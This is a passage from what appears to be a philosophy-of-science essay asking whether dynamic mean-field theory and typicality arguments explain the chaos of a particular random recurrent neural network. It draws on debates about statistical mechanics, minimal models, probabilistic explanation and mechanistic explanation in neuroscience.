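The directions along which A's activity varies most are the leading eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, so they also depend on its weights. The theory of dimension predicts roughly how many directions matter in a large network but does not predict how much each unit contributes to them. In networks of a few thousand units, even the share of variance along the leading direction can differ greatly between draws.

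In *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba measured this share in networks with internal noise and with units whose output keeps rising with the input, but less than proportionally. A parameter p sets how fast the output rises, from p = 0, where it levels off, to p = 1, where the unit is linear. They drew five matrices for networks of 12,000 units. For smaller networks, they used the top-left block of each matrix and rescaled the weights to keep g the same. They ran each network 200 times, with different starting states and noise, and applied principal component analysis to the 200 final states.

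At p = 0.6 and g = 5, the leading direction accounted for the following shares of the variance:

| Units | One of the five matrices | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19% | 19% |
| 4,000 | 61% | 39% |
| 8,000 | 8% | 11% |
| 12,000 | 10% | 8% |

At 4,000 units, the final states of three of the five networks formed two separate clusters. The clusters disappeared at 8,000 units, so anyone who stopped at 4,000 could have mistaken them for a property of large networks.

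The networks differed more from one another when their units were more nearly linear. At p = 0.8 and g = 3.5, the share ranged from 22 to 99.9 per cent among the five networks of 4,000 units, and still ranged from 17 to 49 per cent among networks of 12,000 units. The share depends strongly on p. In one matrix of 4,000 units at g = 3, it was 4.5 per cent at p = 0.4 and 99.7 per cent at p = 0.8. The output of A's units levels off, so we can't tell from these figures how much A would differ from B.

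Mato and colleagues conclude that the activity of finite networks depends appreciably on their size and on the particular random draw. They caution that this does not show that self-averaging fails at infinite size, which would require analyzing how the variance of a specified quantity between draws changes as N grows. The 200 final states come from separate runs and don't show whether the activity ever moves from one cluster to the other, so the two clusters don't prove that a network has two attractors.

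## Explaining a behaviour by showing that almost every network has it

Networks A and B differ in their trajectories, their fixed points and the correlations between their units, but both are probably chaotic. One way to explain A's chaos is to show that nearly every network made by the same recipe is chaotic too. Philosophers call this a typicality explanation. They know it mainly from physics, where it is used to explain how gases behave, and they disagree about whether it works even there.

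### The gas in the box

If a gas starts in the bottom half of a box and nothing holds it there, it soon fills the box, and nobody sees it go back. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, defends the explanation Ludwig Boltzmann gave in the nineteenth century. A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. Letting the gas into the whole box doubles the space available to each molecule, so the range of possible microstates grows by a factor of 2 for each molecule. For 10²⁰ molecules, the total factor has about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. In almost all microstates, therefore, the gas looks evenly spread. Goldstein concludes that the gas will reach one of these microstates quickly unless its law of motion or its starting microstate is "ridiculously special".

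Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, define "typical" formally. Take a set Γ of possible cases, a measure τ that gives the size of any part of it, and a small number ε. A statement is typical if

τ(cases in which the statement is false) / τ(Γ) < ε

For Crane and Wilhelm, the value of ε depends on the context. Physicists who study gases might use 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while biologists who study ion transport in cells might use 10⁻⁴, because cells fail more often than gases do.

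Wilhelm (2019), in *Typical*, offers a general theory of why such facts explain, and argues that typicality differs from probability. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) illustrates the difference with coin tosses. Any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is extremely improbable, but most sequences are typical in their numbers of heads and tails. Something is typical only with respect to some property, so A can be typical in being chaotic even though its exact weights had probability zero.

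### The same argument for network A

The participants in this debate write about gases, quantum systems and the universe, and not about neural networks. Adapted to network A, their reasoning would run as follows:

1. Nearly all networks drawn with g above 1 are chaotic.
2. Network A is a draw with g above 1.
3. Nothing marks A as an exception.

Therefore A is chaotic, and this is why.

The claim about nearly all networks has to specify N as well as g, because it is false for small networks. In the simulations by Engelken and colleagues, most networks of 50 units were not yet chaotic at g = 2. For 1,000 units at g = 1.5, the same simulations suggest that most draws are chaotic, but not that exceptions are as rare as one in ten thousand. Whether chaos counts as typical of networks of A's size therefore depends on ε, and a value suited to gases would be far too strict.

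Crane and Wilhelm point out that two statements can each be typical when their combination is not. Suppose that ε is 1 per cent and that there are 100 independent properties, each missing from 0.9 per cent of draws. Every one of these properties is typical, yet only about 40 per cent of draws have all of them. Since most draws lack at least one typical property, calling A a typical network is not enough to explain everything it does.

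The premise that A is a random draw is more secure than the corresponding premise in physics. Hemmo and Shenker, in *Probability and Typicality in Deterministic Physics*, note that a probability distribution suggests random sampling. If the distribution is over the initial conditions of the universe, the sampling would have to happen outside and before the universe, which they call an "empirically meaningless fairy tale". They read the typicality approach as an attempt to avoid this by treating the measure purely as a measure of size.

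In *On the Approach to Thermal Equilibrium of Macroscopic Quantum Systems* (2009), Goldstein, Lebowitz and three co-authors prove results about most Hamiltonians (the energy functions that fix systems' laws of motion) but say they do not take the actual Hamiltonian to be random.

A computer actually sampled A, so A's chaos was probable in the ordinary sense as well as typical. This makes the argument easier to interpret but also exposes it to the familiar objections to the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that a high probability can explain a single outcome.

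### When is there reason to expect otherwise?

The remaining premise is that nothing marks A as an exception. It comes from another paper by Goldstein, Lebowitz and their co-authors, which Hemmo and Shenker quote. The paper states that if a condition holds for most systems, this may suggest that it holds for a given one, "unless we have reasons to expect otherwise". Network C's training is such a reason, and perfectly symmetric weights would be another, because a symmetric network settles at a fixed point.

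Hemmo and Shenker reject the approach partly because of this step. They separate three claims: that some initial conditions lead to the behaviour and others do not, that nearly all of them lead to it, and that the actual system started from one that does. They do not dispute the first, but argue that the size of a set alone does not show that the actual system belongs to it.

*The Typical Principle* (Wilhelm, 2025) defends the step with a rule of rational belief, which says that you should believe a proposition if it is typically true given your evidence. That seems reasonable for someone who has drawn A but not yet run it. But A's weights are all recorded, so anyone can run two copies from slightly different states and watch them separate. After that, they no longer need the share of chaotic networks in the ensemble to establish that A is chaotic.

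People usually ask for an explanation of something they already know happened. A premise about what someone has reason to expect then seems out of place, because learning more about A should not take away the explanation of its chaos. The premise would be better read as a claim about A itself, that none of its peculiarities is responsible for the chaos. Suppose 50 of A's units happened to form a tightly connected group that would be chaotic even if every other connection were weak. A would still be a draw from an ensemble of mostly chaotic networks, but its chaos would come from that group, and the typicality argument would give the wrong explanation. Such a group is extremely unlikely in a random draw, but only examining A's weights can rule it out.

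In *How Typical!*, Badino distinguishes two meanings of "typically". "Typically, lottery tickets do not win" means that the vast majority do not. "Typically, professional pianists have agile hands" can mean that too, but it can also mean that the training that makes people pianists makes their hands agile. On this second reading, a typical case is a good example of what a process produces. Badino argues that typicality explanations in physics aim to be causal. For random networks, the process is drawing many independent weights with a large enough spread, and the mean-field derivation shows how this leads to chaos. That seems closer to an explanation than the statement that most such networks are chaotic.

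### Counting states does not explain motion

Typicality explanations of gases have a well-known weakness. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, objects that a gas does not move towards evenly spread microstates merely because there are more of them. If the law of motion kept every molecule where it was, evenly spread microstates would still be in the majority, but the gas would never spread.

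Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, adds an example from the physicist and philosopher Jos Uffink. The points on a single trajectory have zero volume in the space of states, so nearly all states lie off it, yet a system on that trajectory stays on it forever.

In a random network with a 1,000-dimensional state space, the silent state is a single point, so by volume almost every state is active, whatever the value of g. Yet at g = 0.9, nearly every large network falls silent from any starting state, whereas someone who only counted states would predict lasting activity.

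Volume is also a less natural measure for the network's states than for a gas's. Physicists favour it for gases partly because the motion of the molecules preserves it, so a region of microstates changes shape over time but not volume. In network A, the decay term −x_i multiplies the volume of every region of states by e^(−1000) in each unit of time.

Frigg's objection does not apply to dynamic mean-field theory, because the theory does not count states. It shows that a positive Lyapunov exponent, which is a property of the motion, is typical. It derives this from the equation of motion, by following how the difference between two copies of a network grows. The explanation therefore rests on that equation, and typicality comes in only because the result holds for nearly every choice of its weights.

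Some defenders of typicality think that Boltzmann's explanation also works this way. In *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, Lazarovici and Reichert (2014) treat the typicality account as continuous with Boltzmann's H-theorem, not as an alternative to it. The theorem derives how the distribution of molecular velocities changes as the molecules collide. Frigg also reports that Goldstein and his colleague Zanghì, when asked, rejected the version that ignores the dynamics, although some of their published remarks read like it.

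The starting state still matters, as it does in Pazó's networks, which can be either silent or chaotic at the same g. The argument for A therefore also needs the premise that A did not start in an exceptional state, such as exact silence, from which it would never become chaotic. Goldstein's condition on the starting microstate of a gas plays the same role.

### Typical laws instead of typical states

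Frigg considers a third version of the argument more promising. It assumes that the Hamiltonian of the gas is itself typical of all possible Hamiltonians, and Frigg proposes chaos as the property that typical Hamiltonians share. This version is much closer to the argument about networks, because each draw of the weights gives a different law of motion for the same 1,000 units. A statement about almost every draw is therefore a statement about almost every law of a certain form.

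Chaos does not guarantee that a gas approaches equilibrium. Some chaotic systems contain surfaces that a trajectory cannot cross, and these could keep the gas from spreading. In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) use a stronger property, epsilon-ergodicity, which means roughly that the motion visits all but a small part of the available states evenly. They argue that typical gas Hamiltonians have this property and that typical initial conditions therefore lead to equilibrium. The argument for A needs no such further step, because chaos is itself the behaviour to be explained.

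Filomeno goes further in *Typicality of Dynamics and Laws of Nature*, concluding that if a stable large-scale pattern arises under nearly any law of motion, the specific law is almost irrelevant to it. Regular behaviour might then not require a specific governing law at all. Filomeno cites particle physics projects that try to recover the known symmetries from a fundamental law chosen almost at random.

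The ensemble of networks supports a more modest claim, because its networks differ only in the values of their weights. They all have the same decay term, the same tanh and independent weights with the same variance. These shared features matter, since replacing tanh with a function that rises steeply at a threshold can remove the transition. Filomeno also gives the general constraints on a system a prominent role once its specific law has become irrelevant.

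The two cases also differ in what "almost every" means. There is no obvious way to assign probabilities to all possible Hamiltonians, so Frigg uses a topological notion instead. Exceptions are negligible if they form a meagre set, a set made up of pieces so thin that none fills any region, however small.

By that standard, which counts only meagre sets as negligible, the silent networks of 1,000 units are not negligible. If every weight is smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, the unit with the largest state receives an input smaller than that state, so its activity decays and the whole network falls silent. Such weights fill a solid block in the space of all possible weights, and a solid block is not meagre. But at g = 1.5 the Gaussian distribution gives this block a probability of about 10^(−1,770,000). Nearly all networks are chaotic relative to this particular measure on the weights,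 so the argument depends on the choice of measure.

### What justifies the measure

Hemmo and Shenker argue that in physics the measure comes from experience. An experimenter prepares many gases in the same way, counts how many spread out, and picks a measure that reproduces the observed frequencies. Many measures would fit these frequencies, and physicists choose among them for simplicity and convenience. But if the measure is chosen to fit how gases behave, using it to explain that behaviour is circular.

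The circularity does not arise for A, because the measure comes from the program that generated its weights, and we can read that program before running any network. It could arise for a brain if the ensemble were fitted to the activity being explained. Dahmen and colleagues used the spread of covariances in the activity of a macaque's motor cortex to estimate how close the cortex is to instability. An ensemble fitted to that spread cannot explain it, although it might explain some other feature of the activity.

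Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, sets two conditions for justifying a measure. The premises must single out one measure, or a group of measures that agree on what is typical, and they must be at least potentially more plausible than postulating the measure. A description of the generating program easily meets both conditions for A, but it is hard to think of premises that would meet them for "networks of 1,000 tanh units" in general.

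The choice of measure looks less important if many measures give the same result. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) proposes that typicality belongs to a class of equivalent measures, because absolutely continuous measures share the same notion of "most". Two measures are equivalent if they assign size zero to the same sets.

This does not help with finite networks, where the exceptions are rare but have nonzero probability. Equivalent measures assign probability zero to the same sets, but they can assign very different probabilities to other sets. For a network of 1,000 units, the Gaussian distributions with g = 0.9 and g = 1.5 are equivalent because both give a positive density to every possible set of 999,000 weights. Yet networks are typically silent under the first distribution and chaotic under the second.

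### Which features of the weights matter

Physicists call a result universal if it is the same for systems that differ in detail. The result for random networks is universal in one respect: within limits, the shape of the weight distribution makes no difference. The following recipes all give each weight a mean of zero, and all but the last give it a variance of g²/N:

| How the weights are drawn, with g = 1.5 | A large network |
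|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | Chaotic |
| +g/√N or −g/√N with equal probability, independently | Chaotic, with the same c(τ) |
| Zero, except for a chance of 1/N of being +g or −g, independently | About 37% of units receive no input and fall silent |
| Gaussian weights with J_ij = J_ji | Settles at a fixed point |
| Independent Gaussian weights with variance 0.81/N | Silent |

The third recipe shows what can go wrong with the shape. Each unit has on average only one incoming connection, however large the network is, so its input is not a sum of many small terms and the central limit theorem does not apply. The averaging calculation fails at the corresponding step because the average fourth power of a weight is now g⁴/N instead of 3g⁴/N², which makes the terms the calculation discards as large as the variance terms it keeps.

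Each weight in the symmetric network has the same distribution as in A, so a histogram of the weights would look the same. But the symmetric network never becomes chaotic, because its weights are not independent. Martorell and colleagues found that giving the weights a small positive mean can also end the chaos.

The substantive assumptions are therefore the mean, the variance, the independence of the weights and a limit on the largest ones. Someone applying the theory to A can defend all of them by pointing to the program that drew the weights, but applying it to cortex requires evidence for each, and independence is probably the hardest to support. It helps that Kadmon and Sompolinsky found the transition in networks with sparse connections and separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, which shows that some of the more obvious differences from cortex do not remove it.

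### Is irrelevance itself an explanation?

Besides defending the choice of measure, universality can help explain behaviour. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that an extremely simplified model can explain the behaviour of real systems without resembling them, provided that one can show why the details that distinguish the systems do not matter. They think the explanation comes from this demonstration rather than from any likeness between model and system.

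Their main example is a model of a fluid as particles that hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Real fluids contain no such grid, but the model's average over many particles reproduces the flow of a liquid through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice and describes how they explain this success. They use the renormalization group, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces neighbouring parts of a system with their average. Systems that differ in detail but that the procedure takes to the same point form a universality class. The procedure removes the irrelevant details and leaves the features that all members share, which for fluids are locality, conservation and symmetry.

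Averaging over the weights resembles Batterman and Rice's example, though they do not discuss random networks. It shows why the shape of the weight distribution does not matter in a large network, and gives the same one-unit equation for every permitted shape. On their account, this is an explanation in itself as well as a justification for using Gaussian weights.

The resemblance is incomplete, because Batterman and Rice want the demonstration to show that the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, and independent weights are not necessary for chaos. Networks with partly symmetric weights can also be chaotic. The calculation shows that independent weights with a large enough variance are sufficient for chaos in a large network, whatever its other details.

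Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections. First, if the grid model explains the fluid because both belong to the same universality class, then the fluid should equally explain the grid model, which nobody believes. Second, belonging to the class is itself a feature that the model and the fluid share, so the account may be a version of the view it opposes, that models explain by sharing features with their targets. Third, a symmetry can explain a fluid's behaviour without explaining why so many fluids have that symmetry.

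The objection about direction is weak in the case of networks, because the recipe for the weights explains the chaos in both A and B. Nobody proposes to explain A's chaos by B's, even though the two networks belong to the same class.

Lange's point about common features is harder to dismiss. The mean, variance and independence of the weights are features of A's recipe, so an explanation that cites them relies on something true of A. The demonstration of irrelevance adds the assurance that no other features need to be cited. Conceding Lange's point would mean giving up the claim that minimal models explain in a special way, but it would not weaken the explanation of the chaos.

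Rice (2020) argues in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* that membership of a universality class can justify using idealized models to explain stable limiting behaviour, whether or not the models represent the causes accurately. The infinite network of mean-field theory is a model of this kind. However, results for infinite networks don't always hold for finite ones. The binary networks of Keup and colleagues, for example, are chaotic at every coupling strength only if they are infinitely large. To apply the limiting result to A, one also has to know that 1,000 units are enough for the result to hold.

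The published defence of Batterman and Rice replies to Lange that minimal models were meant to explain patterns that many different systems share, not particular systems, although one may then use the result to understand a particular case. It cites a distinction that Batterman had drawn earlier with the example of a buckling strut. Someone who asks why the strut buckled may want to know what happened to that strut, or why struts in general buckle at a certain load.

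This reply defends the account by narrowing what it explains. The mean-field calculation explains why networks drawn at g = 1.5 are nearly always chaotic when they are large enough. It does not use A's own weights, so it does not explain how those weights produce A's chaos.

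## Whether the theory explains the network in front of us

Running two copies of network A can confirm that A is chaotic but does not explain why. To investigate why, one can change A's weights and run it again, but dynamic mean-field theory does not use A's weights. Whether the theory can still explain A's chaos depends on three older disputes in philosophy: whether a probability explains a single outcome, whether an explanatory model has to correspond to the parts of a mechanism, and whether facts about a population explain its members. The philosophers in these disputes write about atoms, gases, genes and brains, not random networks, so applying their arguments to A goes beyond what they claim.

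### What a probability can explain

All radium atoms have the same probability of decaying within a given hour. Philosophers disagree about whether that probability explains why a particular atom decayed. Carl Hempel thought a probability explains an outcome if it is high, because he thought explaining something means showing that one should have expected it. Wesley Salmon thought a low probability explains an outcome just as well, provided it is correct. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects both views and holds that a probabilistic theory explains probabilities but never individual outcomes.

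Woodward relies on a dependency account of explanation, in which explaining something means showing what would have made it different. Quantum mechanics explains the chance that a particle passes through an energy barrier it has too little energy to get over, because it shows how that chance depends on the particle's energy and the barrier's height and width. If a barrier lets through one particle in 100, a barrier twice as wide lets through about one in 10,000. But what a single particle does doesn't depend on the chance in this way. If the chance had been one in 50, the particle could still have either passed through or bounced back.

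Woodward argues that a weaker test would count almost anything as an explanation. Under this test, one fact explains another if the second might not have happened without the first. If an atom decays in Los Angeles while the sun is shining in Shanghai, the atom might not have decayed without the sunshine, so the test would count the sunshine as explaining the decay.

Chance events can have explanations. Paresis is a late complication of untreated syphilis. In the philosophers' standard version of the example, about a quarter of untreated patients develop it and nobody else does. If Jones has paresis, Jones's syphilis explains it, because Jones would not have developed paresis without syphilis. A doctor could give this explanation without knowing the probability. Smith also has untreated syphilis but does not develop paresis. That outcome was more likely, at 75 per cent, yet nobody would say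 that Smith's syphilis explains it.

Woodward also denies that probabilities explain what happens in large collections. The laws of large numbers yield only further probabilities, which stay below 1 for any finite number of trials. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the number of heads falls between 6 and 14 is 96 per cent, and the probability that it falls between 2 and 18 is 99.996 per cent. Every distribution gives a high probability to some range if the range is wide enough, so a defender of these explanations also has to say which ranges count.

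This objection applies to self-averaging. If A's mean squared output q is 0.36 at some moment, on Woodward's view the theory explains why a value between 0.30 and 0.38 was likely. It does not explain why A's value is 0.36, or even why it lies in that range. A larger network would narrow the range, but the theory would still explain only why a value in it was likely. Even a probability of 1 would not be enough, because events with probability zero, such as drawing A's exact weights, can happen.

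### Do high probabilities explain better?

Most philosophers who have written on the subject think that probabilities explain outcomes, though they disagree about which outcomes. In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) held that an explanation must make what it explains probable, although he accepted most of the criticism of Hempel. He also required the probability to be objective, since people's expectations do not explain why coins land as they do. Ten tosses of a fair coin have a 99.9 per cent chance of producing at least one tail. For Mellor, that high chance explains the tail, and the coin's fairness explains the chance. A's probability of being chaotic is objective in this sense, because it comes from the program that drew the weights.

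Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues from the practice of physicists that the size of a probability affects how well it explains. Woodward illustrates the argument with a gas that spreads through a box. Statistical mechanics gives the spreading a very high probability, and physicists count the spreading as evidence for the theory. If a theory must explain the evidence that supports it, statistical mechanics explains why this gas spread. A gas that stayed in its corner would plainly count against the theory. But if low probabilities explained as well as high ones, statistical mechanics would explain the stationary gas too, and that gas would also support the theory. High probabilities must therefore explain better. Strevens claims only that low probabilities explain less well, not that they explain nothing.

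Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, answers that biology is a better test. Under the textbook version of Mendel's laws, two brown-eyed parents who each carry one allele for blue eyes have a 25 per cent chance of having a blue-eyed child. Biologists favoured theories that gave correct probabilities, whether high or low, and did not count this low one against Mendel's theory. Clatterbuck concludes that a theory can explain an outcome perfectly well even if it gives that outcome a low probability.

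Woodward thinks both arguments wrongly assume that a theory must explain whatever supports it. General relativity explains why dropped objects fall, but physicists do not cite falling objects as evidence for it, because every rival theory of gravity predicts them too. A coin that lands heads exactly 700 times in 1,000 tosses gives good evidence that its chance of heads is 0.7. Even if the chance is 0.7, that result had a probability of only 2.75 per cent, and statisticians can accept the evidence without deciding whether the bias explains the result. So the gas supports statistical mechanics because the theory gives spreading the right probability, and a rival that made spreading improbable would be wrong. Woodward agrees with Clatterbuck that correctness is what matters, and points out that whether a theory explains individual outcomes is then irrelevant to its support.

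Suppose we draw two random networks of 50 units at g = 4, close to the median onset of chaos that Engelken and colleagues found at that size, and only one is chaotic. If every correct probability explains the outcome, the same recipe explains chaos in one network and its absence in the other. Strevens can say that it explains neither very well. Woodward's answer is that the recipe explains why chaos has roughly the probability it has, and that the difference between the two networks lies in their weights. This seems right to me as a description of practice, since anyone would look at the weights next.

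With 1,000 units at g = 1.5, chaos is more probable, and the recipe feels more like an explanation. Woodward would resist calling it one even if the probability were overwhelming. Someone puzzled by an ice cube melting in warm water learns little from hearing that all such cubes almost certainly melt, because the other cubes are just as puzzling. Statistical mechanics does better because it shows what the high probability of melting depends on. Mean-field theory likewise derives its result from the variance of the weights and the shape of tanh, but on Woodward's view the result is still a probability.

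A reader who agrees with Hempel can reject the dependency account instead, but then irrelevant facts can count as explaining a result just because they give us grounds to expect it. A man who takes birth control pills can confidently expect not to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, a network drawn at g = 1.5 on a Tuesday is almost certain to be chaotic, but the day it was drawn makes no difference.

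### Turning down the weights of one network

We can also use the theory to make a claim about A other than the probability of a single outcome. If we keep A's own pattern of connections, J₀, fixed and change g in J = gJ₀, we intervene on one network and learn what that network does.

Multiplying A's weights by 0.4 lowers g from 1.5 to 0.6, and a short argument shows that A then falls silent from any starting state. Let L = Σ_i ln cosh(x_i), which is zero if the network is silent and positive otherwise. The equation of motion gives

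dL/dt = −Σ_i x_i tanh(x_i) + Σ_ij tanh(x_i) J_ij tanh(x_j)

The first sum is at least Σ_i tanh²(x_i), because tanh(x) is never larger in magnitude than x. The second is at most s Σ_i tanh²(x_i), where s is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2. If s is below 1, L keeps falling until every state is zero. For a large random matrix, s is close to 1.41g, or 0.85 at g = 0.6. A computer can quickly find the exact value for A, and with that value the argument doesn't rely on probability.

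So if A's weights had been 0.4 times as large, A would not have been chaotic. This statement has the form the dependency account requires, and it is about A's chaos rather than the probability of chaos.

By contrast, changing g in the program that draws the weights does nothing to A once the program has produced it. Changing g beforehand and drawing afresh would produce another network. Woodward gives a counterexample to the proposal that a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would have changed the outcome's chance. A fair coin is lying heads up, and nobody has tossed it. Tossing it would have changed the chance of heads, but the lack of a toss doesn't explain why the coin shows heads. The program's g, on its own, is similar, because a lower value would have made chaos improbable without determining what any one network does.

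The two kinds of change coincide if the program starts from the same random seed. It produces the same sequence of standard Gaussian numbers, multiplies them by the new g/√N, and returns A with every weight rescaled. Coupling strength is also a property of A itself, which anyone can measure and change. The root-mean-square size of A's 999,000 weights, multiplied by √1,000, will typically match 1.5 to within about 0.1 per cent. Woodward notes that one can intervene on the distribution of mass in a coin but not separately on its probability of landing heads. A's coupling strength resembles the distribution of mass.

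The argument with L covers only values of g up to about 0.71. Mean-field theory covers larger values. For almost every J₀, it predicts a transition near g = 1 and the rate at which chaos strengthens beyond it. Results about separate draws at two values of g also apply to a single matrix scaled to both values. Suppose that 2 per cent of matrices give an active network at g = 0.9, and 5 per cent fail to give a chaotic one at g = 1.5. Then at most 7 per cent do either, so at least 93 per cent go from silence to chaos when scaled from g = 0.9 to g = 1.5.

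This explains why A is chaotic rather than silent. It explains less about why A is chaotic rather than periodic, because the threshold between periodic and chaotic activity varies with J₀ in finite networks, so that explanation has to come from A's weights.

### Checking A's own matrix

A network could pass the scaling test even if its chaos had a different cause from the one the theory describes. If the chaos came from a tightly connected group of 50 units, as in the earlier example, scaling down all the weights far enough would silence that network too. Other interventions can distinguish the two cases.

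One test is to remove units and leave the remaining weights unchanged. Removing a fraction f of the units leaves each remaining unit with fewer inputs and lowers the effective coupling strength from g to g√(1 − f). Removing 50 units from A lowers it only to 1.46, unless the units are chosen by their weights. Removing 556 lowers it to 1, although the chaos would probably stop earlier, because smaller networks need stronger coupling to be chaotic. If removing one particular group of 50 stopped the chaos, the theory's explanation of the chaos would be wrong.

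| Change to A | Expected result | Grounds for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every weight by 0.4 | Silence | Calculation from A's own weights |
| Multiply every weight by 0.6 | Silence, almost certainly | Mean-field theory, at g = 0.9 |
| Shuffle the weights among the connections | Chaos, very probably | Mean-field theory, at g = 1.5 |
| Remove 50 units | Chaos, very probably | Effective coupling of 1.46 |
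| Remove 700 units | Silence, almost certainly | Effective coupling of 0.82 |
| Replace J_ij by (J_ij + J_ji)/√2 | A fixed point | The energy function of symmetric networks |

The last change makes the weights symmetric but keeps their variance at g²/N. A's chaos therefore depends on the asymmetry of its connections as well as on their strength. The shuffle, by contrast, shows that the chaos does not depend on which connection has which weight.

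Running these checks removes most of the probability from the explanation. The theory has two parts: a network behaves as the mean-field equations describe if its matrix has certain properties, and almost every random matrix has those properties. Only the second part involves probability, and anyone who has established that J₀ has the properties no longer needs that part. Similarly, a geneticist who knows that a child inherited the blue-eye allele from both parents no longer needs the figure of 25 per cent to explain the child's eye colour. Woodward uses this example to show that an explanation of an individual outcome with a low probability can leave that probability out.

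If the property is only that J₀ produces the behaviour the theory predicts, citing it explains nothing. We must be able to establish the property without first observing the chaos. The eigenvalues of J₀ determine whether the silent state is unstable, but the mean-field derivation averages over the weights and provides no test that, applied to a single matrix, would guarantee a positive Lyapunov exponent.

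The theory can still be partly checked on A. From one run of A, one can measure how the slopes tanh′(x) at two times vary together, averaged over units, and use this to construct the valley W(τ) from the two-copy calculation. The lowest energy level in that valley gives a prediction of how fast two copies of A should separate. Since W(τ) comes from a single trajectory, the prediction can be tested by running an actual pair of copies. If they separate at the predicted rate, there is good reason to think that A is chaotic because, as the theory says, differences between the copies pass through many nearly unrelated connections and the units amplify them faster than they decay. The test would then also support, to within the accuracy of the measurement, the claim that A's own connections are unrelated enough for the theory to apply.

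### What the noise corresponds to

Some philosophers of neuroscience would want more than a list of what A's chaos depends on. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to a mechanism's parts, their activities and properties, or the way they are organized. The mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. On their account, a model may simplify, but one that only fits or predicts the behaviour describes it without explaining it.

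One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is a model of finger movements. When people wag their index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, they suddenly switch to moving them in mirror symmetry. A single equation for the timing of one finger relative to the other reproduces the switch. Kaplan and Craver argue that the equation does not explain the switch, because nothing in it represents a component of the nervous system or the body.

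In the one-unit equation of mean-field theory, dx/dt = −x + η(t), the variable x corresponds to the state of a unit in A and the term −x to its decay. The function tanh corresponds to the unit's output function, and the noise η to its total input from the other 999 units. The autocorrelation of η matches that of the inputs in A, averaged over units, but a sample of η does not match the input to unit 17 or to any other unit.

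The self-consistency condition also has a counterpart in the feedback loop through which the units' outputs become their inputs. To test this part of the mapping, an experimenter can cut the loop by disconnecting all of A's units from one another, then feed each unit artificial noise with the autocorrelation that the theory prescribes. Every unit then fluctuates with nearly the same c(τ) as before, but the dynamics are no longer chaotic. Two copies that receive the same noise obey the same equation with the same input, so the difference between them shrinks as e^(−t), which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of −1.

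The chaos therefore depends on the noise coming from the units themselves. A model that treated the noise as a fixed external input would reproduce the activity of each unit but leave out the mechanism of the chaos. The two-copy calculation includes this mechanism because a difference between the units' states in the two copies can change the noise they receive.

Much of the remaining mathematics corresponds to nothing in A. No part of A rolls through a potential as the delay τ increases, and the repeated guessing that finds a self-consistent c(τ) is done by the person solving the equations. This need not trouble Kaplan and Craver, since a method of solution is not a claim about the mechanism. They should be more troubled by how little the theory specifies about A's organization. A mechanistic account usually specifies which parts act on which, while the theory specifies only that the connections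 are many, independent and of a certain typical strength. That may be enough to explain A's chaos, which is unaffected by shuffling the connections, but it can't explain anything that a shuffle would change, such as the correlation between units 3 and 17.

Others deny that every explanation in neuroscience has to describe a mechanism. In *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) discusses normalization, in which the pooled activity of a group of neurons divides each neuron's response. Normalization occurs in many brain areas, apparently through different biological mechanisms. Chirimuuta argues that showing how it helps neurons encode information efficiently can explain why it is so widespread, without describing how any particular circuit carries it out. This argument doesn't help much with A, because nobody built or trained A to encode anything.

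Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, offers a closer parallel. Neurons with different ion channels can start firing in the same way, with the firing rate rising continuously from zero. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of such neurons all reduce to one simple equation. Ross argues, drawing on Batterman and Rice's account of minimal models, that this reduction explains why the neurons behave alike. Averaging over weights likewise explains why networks with different weights behave alike. But explaining what many neurons have in common doesn't show whether a given neuron is one of them. For A, we need the experiments with scaling, removal and the cut loop to determine whether it belongs to the group the theory describes.

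*Explanatory Schemas and the Process of Model Building* criticizes philosophers of idealized models for overemphasizing whether an explanation is causal or statistical. The criticism applies here because the theory describes a causal loop through its statistics, and classifying the theory as causal or statistical would not change which questions about A it can answer.

### Populations and their members

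The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1984 that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of an individual. Suppose a classroom admits only children who read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular pupil does. Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. It changes which variants survive, and therefore what later mutations can build on, so it helps explain how a complex trait arose and why an individual has it.

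Sober defended the claim by arguing that if selection had favoured another trait, this organism would either have kept its own trait or never have existed. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, objects that this test is too strict. In his example, a traveller cannot get from London to Paris because leaves block the line in London and drivers are on strike in Paris. Clearing the leaves would not have been enough, yet they are part of the explanation. Birch prefers a procedure from Strevens, in which we construct the most plausible story where the alternative happens and treat whatever had to change as part of the explanation. By this standard, selection often helps explain the trait. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, adds that both sides need a rule for when an organism in an imagined history is the same individual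 as the actual one.

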